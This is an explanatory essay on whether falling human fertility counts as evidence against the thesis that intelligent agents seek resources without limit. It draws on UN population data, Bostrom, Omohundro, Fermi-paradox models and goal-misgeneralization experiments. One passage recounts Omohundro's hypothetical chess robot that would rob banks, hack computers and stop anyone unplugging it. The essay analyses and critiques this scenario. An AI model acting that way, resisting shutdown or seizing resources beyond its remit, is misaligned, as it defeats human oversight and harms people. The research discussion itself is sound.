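# Does falling human fertility count as evidence that intelligent agents will not expand without limit?

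## The demographic transition and the claim that agents seek resources

The demographic transition is the historical shift of a population from high death and birth rates to low ones. Its most visible effect is rapid population growth, which began around 1800 in some regions and in the mid-twentieth century for the world as a whole. Since then, people have become richer and better educated and have had fewer children. World fertility is now at or near the level at which each generation just replaces the one before.

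The fall in fertility bears on a dispute in philosophy and AI research over whether intelligent agents tend to expand without limit. Humans are the only intelligent agents whose behaviour anyone has recorded over centuries, and many of them had small families once they could afford large ones. Some people take this as evidence against limitless expansion. Others reply that evolution gave humans goals other than reproduction, so birth rates are weak evidence of how hard an agent will pursue the goals it does have. Still others expect low fertility to be temporary, ending when the descendants of the most fertile families make up most of the population.

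### How the transition works

The United Nations' Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) describes the stages of the demographic transition in *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024). Deaths fall first, especially among infants and children, while births stay high. A country with 40 births and 38 deaths a year per 1,000 people barely grows, but if deaths drop to 15 while births stay at 40, it grows by 2.5% a year and doubles in 28 years. Births then begin to fall too, but they exceed deaths by a wide margin for a long time, so growth stays fast. Later the gap narrows, and the population levels off once births and deaths are about equal at low levels, or shrinks if births fall below deaths. UN DESA counts 63 countries and areas whose populations had peaked by 2024, including China, Germany, Japan and Russia. Another 48 should peak by 2054. The remaining 126, including India and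 Nigeria, will probably still be growing then.

Demographers measure childbearing with the total fertility rate (TFR), the number of children a woman would have over her life at the current birth rates for each age. Suppose women aged 15 to 19 have 0.04 births each per year, and the rate is 0.11 at ages 20 to 24, 0.12 at 25 to 29, 0.09 at 30 to 34, 0.05 at 35 to 39, 0.02 at 40 to 44 and close to zero after that. The rates sum to 0.43. A woman spends five years in each age band, so the TFR is 5 × 0.43, or 2.15. Our World in Data (2024), a website that publishes long-run statistics, calculates its figures for the continents this way. Actual women may not experience these exact rates over their lives. If many women postpone their first child, the TFR falls for some years even if they all eventually have as many children as their mothers did.

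Replacement level is the fertility at which each generation is as large as the last, about 2.1 children per woman where mortality is low. It is above two because mothers bear about 105 boys for every 100 girls, and some girls die before they can have children. If 98 of every 100 girls survive, 2.1 children per woman gives 2.1 × (100/205) × 0.98, or almost exactly one surviving daughter. If only 93 survive, replacement takes 2.2 children. Because more girls die young in poor countries, the threshold for the whole world is somewhat above 2.1.

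When fertility stays above or below replacement, the effect compounds over generations. Where mortality is low, a total fertility rate of 4.2 makes each generation twice the size of the last, and a rate of 1.4 makes it two-thirds the size. At 1.4, fewer than two people remain after ten generations for every hundred at the start. Nearly a fifth of countries and areas are already below 1.4, including Italy, South Korea and Spain. For the 24 of these countries whose populations have peaked, UN DESA puts the probability of a return to 2.1 within thirty years at 0.1%.

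World fertility has fallen steeply, though not smoothly. FRED's *Fertility Rate, Total for the World* (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's copy of a World Bank series, shows a high of 5.3 children per woman in 1963. The rate had halved by 2003, hardly moved between 2004 and 2009, and then fell again, to 2.19 in 2024. UN DESA's figure for 2024 is 2.25. According to the Population Reference Bureau's *Beyond the Headlines*, two-thirds of all people now live in countries with a total fertility rate below 2.1, while women in Africa still have 4.1 children on average. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that the world may already have fallen below replacement in 2026, according to the Chinese news report *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (红星新闻, 2026).

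Population keeps growing after fertility falls to replacement. Past growth has left the world with many young people, and even if they have only two children each, births will outnumber deaths until that large generation grows old. Demographers call this momentum, and UN DESA expects it to account for 79% of population growth up to 2054. In UN DESA's central projection, the world's population rises from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the chance of a peak before the end of the century at 80%, compared with the UN's estimate of about 30% ten years earlier.

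The date and height of the peak have shifted with each recent edition. According to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024), the 2019 edition projected 10.9 billion people in 2100 and no peak by then, the 2022 edition projected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086, and the 2024 edition moved the peak to 2084. UN DESA assumes that fertility will recover slightly in countries where women have fewer than two children on average. If it does not, the peak will come sooner and be lower.

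The UN usually revises these figures every two years, so a new edition was due in 2026, but it has not appeared. In October the UN Population Division still presented the 2024 edition as its flagship report, and Our World in Data expects its next update in July 2027.

### The claim that agents seek resources

The other half of the question comes from the theory of artificial agents. In this literature, an agent is roughly any system that has goals and chooses its actions to achieve them. A final goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps to achieve something else. If a person is saving money to sail round the world, the voyage is the final goal and the money is an instrumental one.

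In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would share a set of "basic drives" almost regardless of what their designers built them to do. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, applies the argument to a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. More computing power to run its algorithms would increase its expected wins, and so would more money, which could buy chess books and tutors. Nothing in its goal counts against getting either dishonestly, so a robot that maximised expected wins would break into computers and rob banks. It would also prevent anyone from unplugging it, since an unplugged robot wins no games. Omohundro thinks the same reasoning holds for most goals, because most goals require physical and computational resources, and more resources usually bring better results.

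Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) argues that if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources help you play better, then you should try to get more resources. Omohundro applies this reasoning to any system that is trying to accomplish something, not only to machines, so human behaviour can count as evidence for or against it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. This is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In a looser statement just before this one, Bostrom refers to "almost any" intelligent agent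 instead of "many". Bostrom discusses five such things: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and resources.

The argument depends mostly on the step from "useful for almost any goal" to "sought by almost any agent". For resources, Bostrom gives two reasons to accept that step, even for an agent that has no rivals, no neighbours to impress, and enough to run its mind in comfort. First, with mature technology an agent could turn raw matter and energy into nearly anything, including more computation, backup systems and defences, so almost no goal would run out of uses for them. Second, getting more would take far less effort. An agent that could build one von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that makes copies of itself from the material it finds, could settle much of the observable universe with only the effort of building that first probe, so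 even a small benefit would make expansion worthwhile.

Both reasons assume a very advanced agent. Bostrom acknowledges that gaining more resources may often not be worth the effort for agents that cannot easily acquire them or turn them into something useful, or for agents that face competitors of similar strength. Humans are in both situations, so the argument for unlimited acquisition is weakest for the only agents whose history we can study.

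Bostrom also dislikes Omohundro's word "drive", because it suggests an urge that the agent feels and must struggle to resist. Most people in modern societies have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would call that a drive. An instrumental goal lasts only as long as it is useful, so people may pursue money eagerly for decades and then retire.

### Three claims of rising strength

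In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad separates Bostrom's two steps and adds a third claim that arguments about AI catastrophe need. Goal Realization is the claim that several things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that these agents would be likely to pursue those things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and disastrously lose its power.

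Goal Realization can be true while Goal Pursuit is false, because agents have more than one goal. Thorstad says that money from robbing a bank would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob one tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want to be paid, but far fewer would seriously harm others for a fortune, and very few try to take over the world, partly because the prospect does not appeal to them. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments, informal and mathematical, fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, though he does not claim to have shown that it is false.

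An advocate of the thesis can answer that the chess robot is dangerous because it has none of Thorstad's scruples. This is a fair answer about the robot, but it does not support a claim about agents in general until someone shows that most of them are more like the robot than like Thorstad.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to make "almost any goal" precise, which bears on how strongly the thesis predicts what an agent will do. He represents an agent's final goals by a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and imagines drawing that function at random, with no outcome favoured in advance and no assignment of numbers ruled out. Roughly, a goal is a convergent instrumental goal if an agent whose final goals were drawn this way would more likely than not have reason to pursue it.

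A small example shows why power tends to pass this test. An agent must choose between two doors. Behind the left door it can pick outcome A or B, and behind the right door it can only have C. Each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a 2/3 probability that the left door is the better choice. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's preferences should therefore bet on the left door, which offers more options. If the right door offered a choice between C and D, with all four outcomes equally likely to be the favourite, the probability would be 1/2 and the observer would have no reason to favour either door.

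Tarsney proves that no convergent instrumental goal can rank all the options an agent might face, so cases of this second kind are common enough to matter. He finds some truth in the claim that agents seek power by default, but thinks it may be of limited use for prediction, except for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Ordinary parents have no such chance. The random draw also represents ignorance of what an agent wants, and we know a good deal about what people want. For both reasons, the thesis is a fairly weak basis for predicting how a human family will behave.

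### Three senses of expansion

Much of the disagreement over fertility comes from using the word "expansion" for three different things. Reproductive expansion is an agent making more offspring or copies of itself. A couple who raise eight children on a small farm expand in this sense, even if they never buy another field. Resource expansion is an agent gaining control of more energy, matter, money or power, however many copies of it there are. The couple's childless neighbour expands in this sense by buying the rest of the valley. Lineage expansion is the growth of a whole family line, population or civilisation, whatever its individual members want. For example, world population will probably grow by another two billion even though the average woman has fewer children than her mother had.

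These can conflict. If the couple divide the farm among eight heirs, each starts out poorer than the parents were. The neighbour owns a valley but has no heirs.

Instrumental convergence, as Bostrom and Omohundro state it, concerns resources and survival. Offspring are not among Bostrom's five goals. He mentions reproduction and the protection of offspring earlier, in a list of motives that one might expect in an evolved creature but that an artificial mind need not have. His account of resources includes reproduction by von Neumann probes, but only as a way to collect matter and energy for an agent that might itself remain single. Omohundro discusses replication under the heading of self-protection. A system with copies in several places can survive the loss of one, and several copies may achieve more than one could, depending on the goal. His one-sentence version includes the same condition,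 saying that a chess-playing system should copy itself if the copies will play more chess.

On this theory, an agent has reason to make copies only when they serve its goals. The expectation that people will have as many children as they can support comes instead from evolutionary biology and the idea of inclusive genetic fitness, which is the success of an organism's genes in later generations, counting copies carried by relatives.

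### What it takes for falling fertility to count as evidence

An observation supports a hypothesis to the degree that it is likelier if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. It counts against the hypothesis if it is less likely, and if it is equally likely either way it is no evidence at all, however striking it may be. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis and E for the observation:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

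The left side is the odds on H after seeing E. The first factor on the right is the odds beforehand, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence.

One hypothesis is that capable agents, as they grow rich, make as many offspring as they can support. Suppose a worldwide fall in fertility had a 5% chance of happening if this were true and a 50% chance if it were false. The likelihood ratio would be 1/10, so someone who began at even odds should move to odds of 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. These figures are invented, but it is hard to think of plausible ones that would leave the hypothesis credible.

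A fall in fertility is not surprising under the hypothesis that capable agents keep seeking more resources as they grow rich. Children take money and time, so a person determined to get rich might well have fewer of them. If the chance of the fall is 50% whether or not the hypothesis is true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. If the chance is 60% when the hypothesis is true and 50% when it is false, the fall is weak evidence for the hypothesis. To treat the fall as evidence against it, one would have to show that whatever reduced the desire for children also reduced the desire for resources.

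Falling fertility is weak evidence about whether lineages will keep expanding, because world fertility has been falling only since the 1960s, or for two or three generations. Over that period, a permanent decline would look the same as a temporary one in which a few high-fertility families were still too small a share of the population to affect the average.

Human behavior cannot test Thorstad's Goal Realization, because money would be useful to a hermit whether or not the hermit wants any. It can test Goal Pursuit, but only for the kind of agent observed. According to UN DESA, all populations are moving toward longer lives and smaller families. Its data cover 237 countries and areas, too many for the pattern to be chance, but these are not 237 independent tests of a claim about agents in general. Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of all possible minds,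 and human brains as nearly identical. A regularity found throughout that cluster may come from intelligence or from something peculiar to humans, and data from more countries cannot settle which.

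## The case that falling fertility counts against expansion drives

People who see falling fertility as evidence against expansion drives argue that if intelligence and abundant resources together made agents multiply, we would have seen it by now. Over the past two centuries, humans gained enough food, medicine and wealth to raise far more children than their ancestors could, yet almost everywhere they have fewer.

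Human evolution strengthens the argument. Every ancestor of every living person reproduced, so humans are more likely to have a drive to multiply than any mind that engineers might design. If people who could afford eight children stop at two, it is hard to see why an agent without that ancestry would want copies of itself for their own sake.

### Malthus's prediction

Thomas Robert Malthus expected the opposite in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). He argued that population doubles every 25 years when nothing checks it, as it had in the United States, while food production can grow by at most a fixed amount every 25 years. Britain had about seven million people, and Malthus supposed that it could feed exactly that many. After 25 years there would be 14 million people and food for 14 million. After 50 years there would be 28 million people and food for 21 million, and after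 a century, 112 million people and food for 35 million. Something would therefore have to limit the population long before then.

Malthus thought that people, unlike plants and animals, reflect before they reproduce. A man asks himself whether he can feed his children, whether he will have to work harder, and whether a large family will lower his rank. He believed these worries delayed many marriages, but that once labourers were tolerably comfortable, they would marry more freely, and their numbers would rise until the comfort was gone. He wrote that population "does invariably increase where there are the means of subsistence".

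That last claim has failed. World population grew from just under one billion to more than eight, but births fell first and furthest in countries with plenty of food. Germany and Japan passed their peak populations without running short of food. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018) estimate in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* that the world's existing cropland could feed about 17 billion people at 2012 yields if everyone ate a vegetarian diet and wasted nothing. Real diets and waste lower that number, but UN DESA projects that population will peak at only 10.3 billion.

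A defender of Malthus could answer that the doubling rule applies only when nothing checks population, and that Malthus admitted no country had ever been in that state. This defends the rule but not the expectation that people will relax their restraint as they become more comfortable, which is what matters for a claim about rich and capable agents.

### The empty galaxy

Writers on extraterrestrial life have extended the argument from humans to intelligent agents in general. They start from a question the physicist Enrico Fermi asked in 1950, "Where is everybody?" *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) quotes the astronomer Michael Hart, who in 1975 imagined humans sending expeditions to the hundred nearest stars at a tenth of the speed of light. If each colony then sent out more expeditions without a pause, they would cross most of the galaxy within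 650,000 years. The galaxy's disk is about ten billion years old, so anyone who wanted to fill it has had time to do so many times over. Hart concluded that there is nobody else in the galaxy.

Newman and Sagan (1978) gave an early reply based on slow population growth. *Galactic Civilizations* models settlement as a gradual diffusion in which only frontier worlds send out colonists. If each colony's population grows until its planet is full, settlers from the nearest civilisation would need about 30 million years to reach Earth. If the civilisation keeps its population constant, they would need 13 billion years, nearly the age of the universe.

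Hart had already objected that a loss of motivation explains the silence only if it affects every civilisation. Newman and Sagan answered that crowding does affect every civilisation. If a population kept growing at 2% a year, as the human population then was, even colonists travelling at the speed of light would find every habitable planet within reach as crowded as Earth after 500 years. All civilisations must therefore limit births sooner or later. In *Xenology*, the astrophysicist and novelist David Brin complained that Newman and Sagan were trying to "make excuses for extraterrestrials", and the complaint has some merit. A population whose growth must eventually slow can still grow at first, and even slow growth would spread a civilisation much sooner than zero growth would.

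The physicist Claudius Gros relied more directly on human birth rates in *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe* (2005). People had taken for granted that humans have an innate drive to multiply, because life on Earth tends to spread into every habitable niche. Gros observed that the sharp fall in births in industrial countries had led many to doubt this. If we do not know whether our own species will stay committed to expansion, we cannot assume that other species will.

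Gros put the doubt into a model with two kinds of civilisation, expanding (E) and stagnant (S), each of which can turn into the other. With simplified letters, the equations are:

dE/dt = (g − x − q)E + rS + b

dS/dt = qE − (y + r)S + a

Here g is the rate at which an expanding civilisation founds colonies, q is the rate at which expanding civilisations lose interest in expanding, and r is the rate at which stagnant ones regain it. Expanding civilisations die out at rate x and stagnant ones at rate y. New expanding civilisations arise independently at rate b, and new stagnant ones at rate a. Fermi's question assumes that q and r are zero. In that case the number of expanding civilisations, E, grows exponentially whenever g is greater than x, and a single early civilisation would have filled the galaxy.

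Now suppose expanding civilisations do lose interest and, for simplicity, never regain it. Each one then founds g/(x + q) colonies on average before it stops or dies out. This number works like a fertility rate with a replacement level of one. If it is 0.8, a founding civilisation has 0.8 colonies on average, these have 0.64 between them, and the total over all generations is only four. The galaxy could hold many civilisations, some of them expanding at any given time, and still be mostly empty.

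The result holds only if some stagnant civilisations die out or never resume expanding. Otherwise, the pauses would delay growth without preventing it, because each civilisation would still spend as long expanding in total. Gros does not estimate any of the model's rates, and describes all reasoning about extraterrestrials as educated guesses. The model also allows for exceptional civilisations that never lose interest in expanding. Gros argues that these would add colonies only at a steady pace, provided the colonies do not inherit their founders' commitment.

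Falling fertility is a reason to take seriously that q may be greater than zero, since at least one intelligent species has changed its reproductive behaviour within a few generations. It does not show how large q is.

### Depopulation as a general fate

Later writers have made a stronger claim, that every intelligent species will stop replacing itself. Big Think's *How the pursuit of pleasure could doom all intelligent life* argues that evolution rewarded sex, romance and the care of children with pleasure, but that intelligent beings then invent contraceptives, entertainment and artificial companions, which let them have much of the pleasure without the children. It argues that this will happen wherever intelligence evolves and will end in a gradual and contented extinction. James W. Lucas, in Compact's *Only Religion Can Deliver a Star Trek Future*, also holds that any advanced civilisation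 that follows our present path will collapse demographically once it can limit births.

If the world's total fertility rate settled permanently at 1.35, the population would fall from UN DESA's projected peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s to about ten million around 2550. With replacement at 2.1, each generation would be 64% as large as the last, a decline of about 1.5% a year if a generation lasts 30 years.

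But the result depends almost entirely on the assumed fertility rate. The same calculation leaves about two billion people in 2550 at 1.9 children per woman, and more than 40 billion at 2.3. A difference of less than one child per woman, sustained for sixteen generations, changes the result about four-thousandfold, and nobody can forecast fertility that accurately for the 2100s, let alone the 2500s.

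An earlier forecast went wrong in the opposite direction. The astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner (1975), in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, argued that not even perfect technology for interstellar travel could solve the problem of population growth. As Mullan and Haqq-Misra recount, von Hoerner used a formula that fitted population history from antiquity to the mid-twentieth century, in which the growth rate itself rises in proportion to the number of people:

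dN/dt = kN², with k = 5 × 10⁻¹² per person per year

A population that obeys this equation becomes infinite after 1/(kN) years. With 3.7 billion people, that takes 54 years, which put the date at 2026. The formula had fitted many centuries of data, but it failed within a few decades because people changed their behaviour. A projection based on about sixty years of falling fertility is at least as vulnerable to this kind of error.

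Even if human fertility stays low permanently, one species is a small sample. To illustrate, suppose that every intelligent species has the same unknown chance of losing interest in growth, and that before looking at humans we considered every value of that chance equally likely. After we see one species lose interest, the probability that the next n species all do so is 2/(n + 2). For one further species this is 2/3, so the human case is some evidence. For ten species it is 1/6, and for a hundred about 2%. Answering Hart's objection requires an explanation that covers every species. Someone who thinks that any technological species will find contraception easy and children costly can reasonably start with a higher estimate, but that estimate rests on a theory of why fertility fell, not on the fall alone.

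A further difficulty is that a declining species might build machines to do its work, and machines that pursued goals could go on expanding after their makers had gone. Big Think avoids this difficulty by assuming that natural selection produces only sentient intelligence, and that AI without sentience has no agency and remains a tool. But the theory of instrumental convergence does not require agents to be sentient, and Bostrom's self-copying probe could settle a galaxy without feeling anything. We see no such machines spreading among the stars, but using this as evidence that machines never become agents of this kind assumes that other civilisations existed and declined, which the silence was supposed to help establish.

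The silence is weak evidence for depopulation, because we would expect it just as much if intelligent life were extremely rare. *The Great Filter* (Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra, 2026) describes the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that at least one step in evolution must be extremely improbable. If that step comes before intelligence, the silence is due to the absence of other civilizations rather than to their falling birth rates.

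Infrared searches for alien civilisations could also miss a great deal of expansion. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2026) calculates what its method would detect if an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy near ours, pointed it at the Sun's neighbourhood. Even a complete shell of solar collectors around the Sun would be about ten times too faint to detect. Searches of this kind can detect only civilisations that capture some twenty orders of magnitude more starlight in space than humans do.

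### Limits, needs and preferences

Some explanations of the silence resemble the argument from fertility but imply different things about what agents want. Haqq-Misra and Baum propose that intelligent civilisations cannot sustain exponential growth. Earth has a finite mass and receives sunlight at a constant rate, so consumption of its resources cannot grow exponentially for ever. A civilisation that tries to keep growing exponentially will either switch to slower growth or collapse, as Haqq-Misra and Baum believe Easter Island's population did after depleting its resources.

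A civilisation that grows until it exhausts its planet may have had a very strong drive to expand, so its collapse would not be evidence against such a drive. To tell whether a limit or a preference is holding growth back, we can look at what happens when the limit is relaxed. If scarcity holds a population back, the population should grow when food and wealth increase, as Malthus predicted. Human fertility fell as they increased, so for most countries a preference for fewer children, or at least for things that compete with children, is the better explanation.

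Haqq-Misra and Baum mention that human population growth is slowing and that some peoples, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, never grew exponentially. These cases show that intelligence is compatible with slow growth. But they also allow that a slowly growing civilisation could colonise space, and that exponential growth might be safe until a civilisation has filled its solar system. Their proposal would hold even if every agent wanted as much as it could get.

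*Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (Kopparapu, Kofman and colleagues, 2024) concludes that extraterrestrials may not have to expand "for reasons of subsistence", because a civilisation needs little energy. It uses a figure of 75 gigajoules per person per year, the level at which earlier research suggests human well-being may peak. At that level, ten billion people would need 750 exajoules a year, which present-day solar panels could supply from 3% of Earth's land. Thirty billion people would need panels on 8.9% of the land. A civilisation at the first stage of the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's scale, which uses all the sunlight reaching its planet, would have about two thousand times as much energy as thirty billion people would need.

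That conclusion is plausible, but it concerns subsistence, and Omohundro and Bostrom expect agents to seek resources well beyond that point. Kopparapu and colleagues do consider uses beyond subsistence, but they doubt that even large physics experiments and interstellar travel would require a significant fraction of a star's output. Whether an agent runs out of uses for energy depends on its goals, so a calculation based on human well-being cannot settle the question.

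Human energy use is also weaker evidence than falling births that expansion will stop. The world used 604 exajoules in 2022, or about 75 gigajoules per person, so average use had already reached the level that Kopparapu and colleagues regard as sufficient. They cite a projection of about 715 exajoules for 2030. Some of this growth will come from poor people catching up, which fits their view. But a reader of the space blog Centauri Dreams objected that the very wealthy keep accumulating more and other people try to follow them, so what counts as enough keeps rising. Another reader pointed out that artificial intelligence increases the demand for energy even when the population is stable.

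Kopparapu and colleagues leave open whether life tends to use as much energy as it can or only as much as it needs for an optimal existence. They think the second may be more likely, because the environment always imposes limits. Their earlier argument was about needs, but this reason is about limits, and it does not show that an agent would stop expanding while it still had room.

### How far the evidence reaches

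The likelihood test from the previous section can show how much the fall in fertility should change the mind of someone who expects the desires for offspring and for resources to go together. In an example with invented figures, a person thinks there is a 40% chance that capable agents want as many offspring and as many resources as possible, a 40% chance that they want only the resources, and a 20% chance that they want neither. A worldwide fall in fertility had a 5% chance in the first case and a 50% chance in each of the other two.

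| What capable agents want as much of as possible | Probability before | Chance of the fall | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring and resources | 40% | 5% | 6% |
| Resources only | 40% | 50% | 63% |
| Neither | 20% | 50% | 31% |

The odds that agents want as many offspring as possible fall tenfold, from 2:3 to 1:15. The probability that they want as many resources as possible (the sum of the first two rows) falls only from 80% to 69%. It falls at all because this person believed that agents who want unlimited offspring always want unlimited resources too.

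Falling fertility is strong evidence that intelligence and wealth do not by themselves make an agent want as many offspring as it can support. By itself, this supports a conclusion only about reproductive expansion. To extend the argument to resource expansion, its supporters need evidence about what people do with the time and money they no longer spend on children, or evidence about other ambitions, such as the fact that most people have no interest in ruling the world.

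Even if most families have fewer children, a lineage can keep expanding through groups that continue to grow, and one such group may be enough. Lucas predicts demographic collapse for every advanced civilisation, but he also reports that Israel has 2.9 children per woman and that the Amish, a Christian community in North America, grew from about 5,000 people in 1900 to almost 400,000.

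## The reply that evolved goals came apart from reproduction

Someone who expects agents to seek resources can accept that most people want few children. On this reply, evolution gave humans goals that used to result in many children, such as sex, status and caring for the young, rather than the goal of reproducing as much as possible. People still pursue those goals energetically, even though doing so now results in fewer children. Birth rates are then evidence of what humans want, but only weak evidence of how far an agent will go to get what it wants.

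### How the goals came apart

Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which includes the copies of an organism's genes that its relatives carry. A child inherits half of its mother's genes, and a niece shares a quarter of her aunt's on average. A childless woman who helps her sister raise two extra children therefore does as much for her own genes as if she had one child.

No animal could aim at fitness directly, because a choice's effect on it appears only generations later, and for most of history nobody knew that genes existed. But genes could spread by giving people desires for things that usually went with having descendants, such as food, sex, the respect of others and the company of children. These are proxies for fitness, and wealth and status were often good ones. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* reviews earlier research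 in which richer and higher-ranking people in small-scale societies, especially men, often had more children, though many studies found no link or the opposite one.

Modern life then separated the proxies from reproduction. Contraception let people have sex without having children, and pursuing status came to require years of education and work that people might otherwise have spent raising a family. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* reviews evolutionary explanations and lists one version of this idea as "adaptive lag", meaning that natural selection has not shaped human psychology to choose the best family size.

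People would behave very differently if they wanted to spread their genes, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book on the dangers of advanced AI. Sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors. If people cared about genetic fitness for its own sake, they would pay the banks instead, and would compete to donate as they now compete for promotions or admission to elite universities. Most tyrants did not try to use their power to have thousands of children. The blogger Dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, mentions a Dutch sperm donor who may have 1,000 biological children, yet few men follow his example.

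Yudkowsky and Soares use a thought experiment to separate love of children from interest in genes. They imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with different molecular machinery. The child becomes immune to every illness and stays healthy for longer, with the same personality. They expect that many parents would be thrilled, and that almost everyone would accept the treatment once it was cheap and reliable, even though the child would no longer carry the parents' genes. This is only a prediction, because nobody has offered parents the choice. Sperm banks are better evidence, because men can already choose to donate.

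The reply about birth rates needs only the modest conclusion that people regularly trade genetic fitness against other things. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares hopes this is uncontroversial. He distinguishes it from a more disputed claim about AI, that the future would not be particularly good if an AI valued goodness only in the way that humans value genetic fitness. Someone can accept the claim about people and still reject the one about AI.

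Affection for children is harder to fit into this account than sex or status. Contraception explains how people can have sex without having children, but not why a couple who love their two children and could afford a third stop there. Perhaps they want a third but would rather spend the time and money on other things. Or perhaps two children are enough to satisfy the desire. Both explanations are consistent with the claim that humans have goals other than reproduction, but if two children are enough, at least one strong human desire has a natural stopping point.

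### The agent that collected keys

Machine-learning researchers have deliberately produced a similar separation, which they call goal misgeneralization. A learner keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, and training strengthens the tendencies that earn reward.

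In one experiment, an agent moved through mazes with keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key, and the researchers rewarded the agent only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It still navigated competently, but it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. The spare keys were useless, and fetching them delayed the reward.

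*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) returns to this game and shows why training could not correct the mistake. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves almost exactly like one that values only chests, since both fetch all three keys and open three chests. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that values only chests needs three keys, while the other makes long detours for the remaining seven.

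Each part of the experiment has a counterpart in the story about human evolution.

| | The maze | Human evolution |
|---|---|---|
| What does the shaping | Reinforcement learning | Natural selection |
| What it favours | Opening chests | Inclusive genetic fitness |
| The proxy | Collecting keys | Sex, status, affection for children |
| Why the two went together | Keys were scarce, so each one opened a chest | Sex led to births, and status often helped people to raise more children |
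| What changed | Keys became plentiful | Contraception and wealth |
| What survived the change | Skill at moving through mazes | Intelligence and the ability to plan |
| The result | Detours for useless keys | Satisfied desires and few children |

Langosco and colleagues make the comparison, observing that humans care more about food or love than about how many descendants they have. They expect learners to pick up proxies that are simpler than the real objective or that provide reward more often. Eating a good meal is rewarding right away, but it takes most of a lifetime to find out how many grandchildren one will have.

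Goal misgeneralization differs from ordinary failure because the agent remains skilled. A starving couple may have few children because they cannot raise more, whereas a couple who plan two careers, a house and one child are very good at getting what they want. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that if an agent misjudges which outcomes are good, understanding the world better can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. Human intelligence lowered fertility in this way by producing the contraceptive pill.

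The experiments involved small neural networks playing simple video games, so they show that an agent can learn a goal different from the one training rewarded, but not how often this happens in more capable agents. Langosco and colleagues inferred the agents' goals from their behaviour, and acknowledge that other goals might explain it. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. By analogy, if our ancestors had lived with reliable contraception for thousands of generations, we might want children more directly, and some people expect future selection to have this effect.

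### Whether evolution failed at all

Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that this story gets the result backwards. There are eight billion humans, and Cannell estimates that our species has been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. If intelligence regularly caused species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of dinosaur or elephant cities, but we have found none. Cannell also points out that something like the condom has existed for at least 5,000 years and that many premodern peoples knew of herbal contraceptives, yet humans kept multiplying.

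Readers of Cannell's post objected that natural selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, whether or not the population grows. One reader described a gene that helps its carriers but harms everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that carriers have 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but everyone becomes less fertile as the gene spreads. In a population of 1,000, half of them carriers, the 500 carriers might leave 495 offspring and the 500 non-carriers only 450. The gene's share would rise from 50% to 52%, while the population would fall to 945. Selection could continue until every member had the gene and the population died out.

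By this standard, a couple who have one child while their neighbours have four are doing badly, no matter how many humans there are. Cannell replies that selection also acts on groups and species, and that humans have done well by any reasonable measure.

The two sides are mostly measuring different things. The human lineage has grown enormously, to eight billion people, but largely because deaths fell before births did. People fought hunger and disease because they wanted to live and wanted their children to live, which did not require wanting as many descendants as possible. Cannell's figures are a bigger problem for the view that intelligence prevents a lineage from growing, since the human lineage grew while its members pursued other goals.

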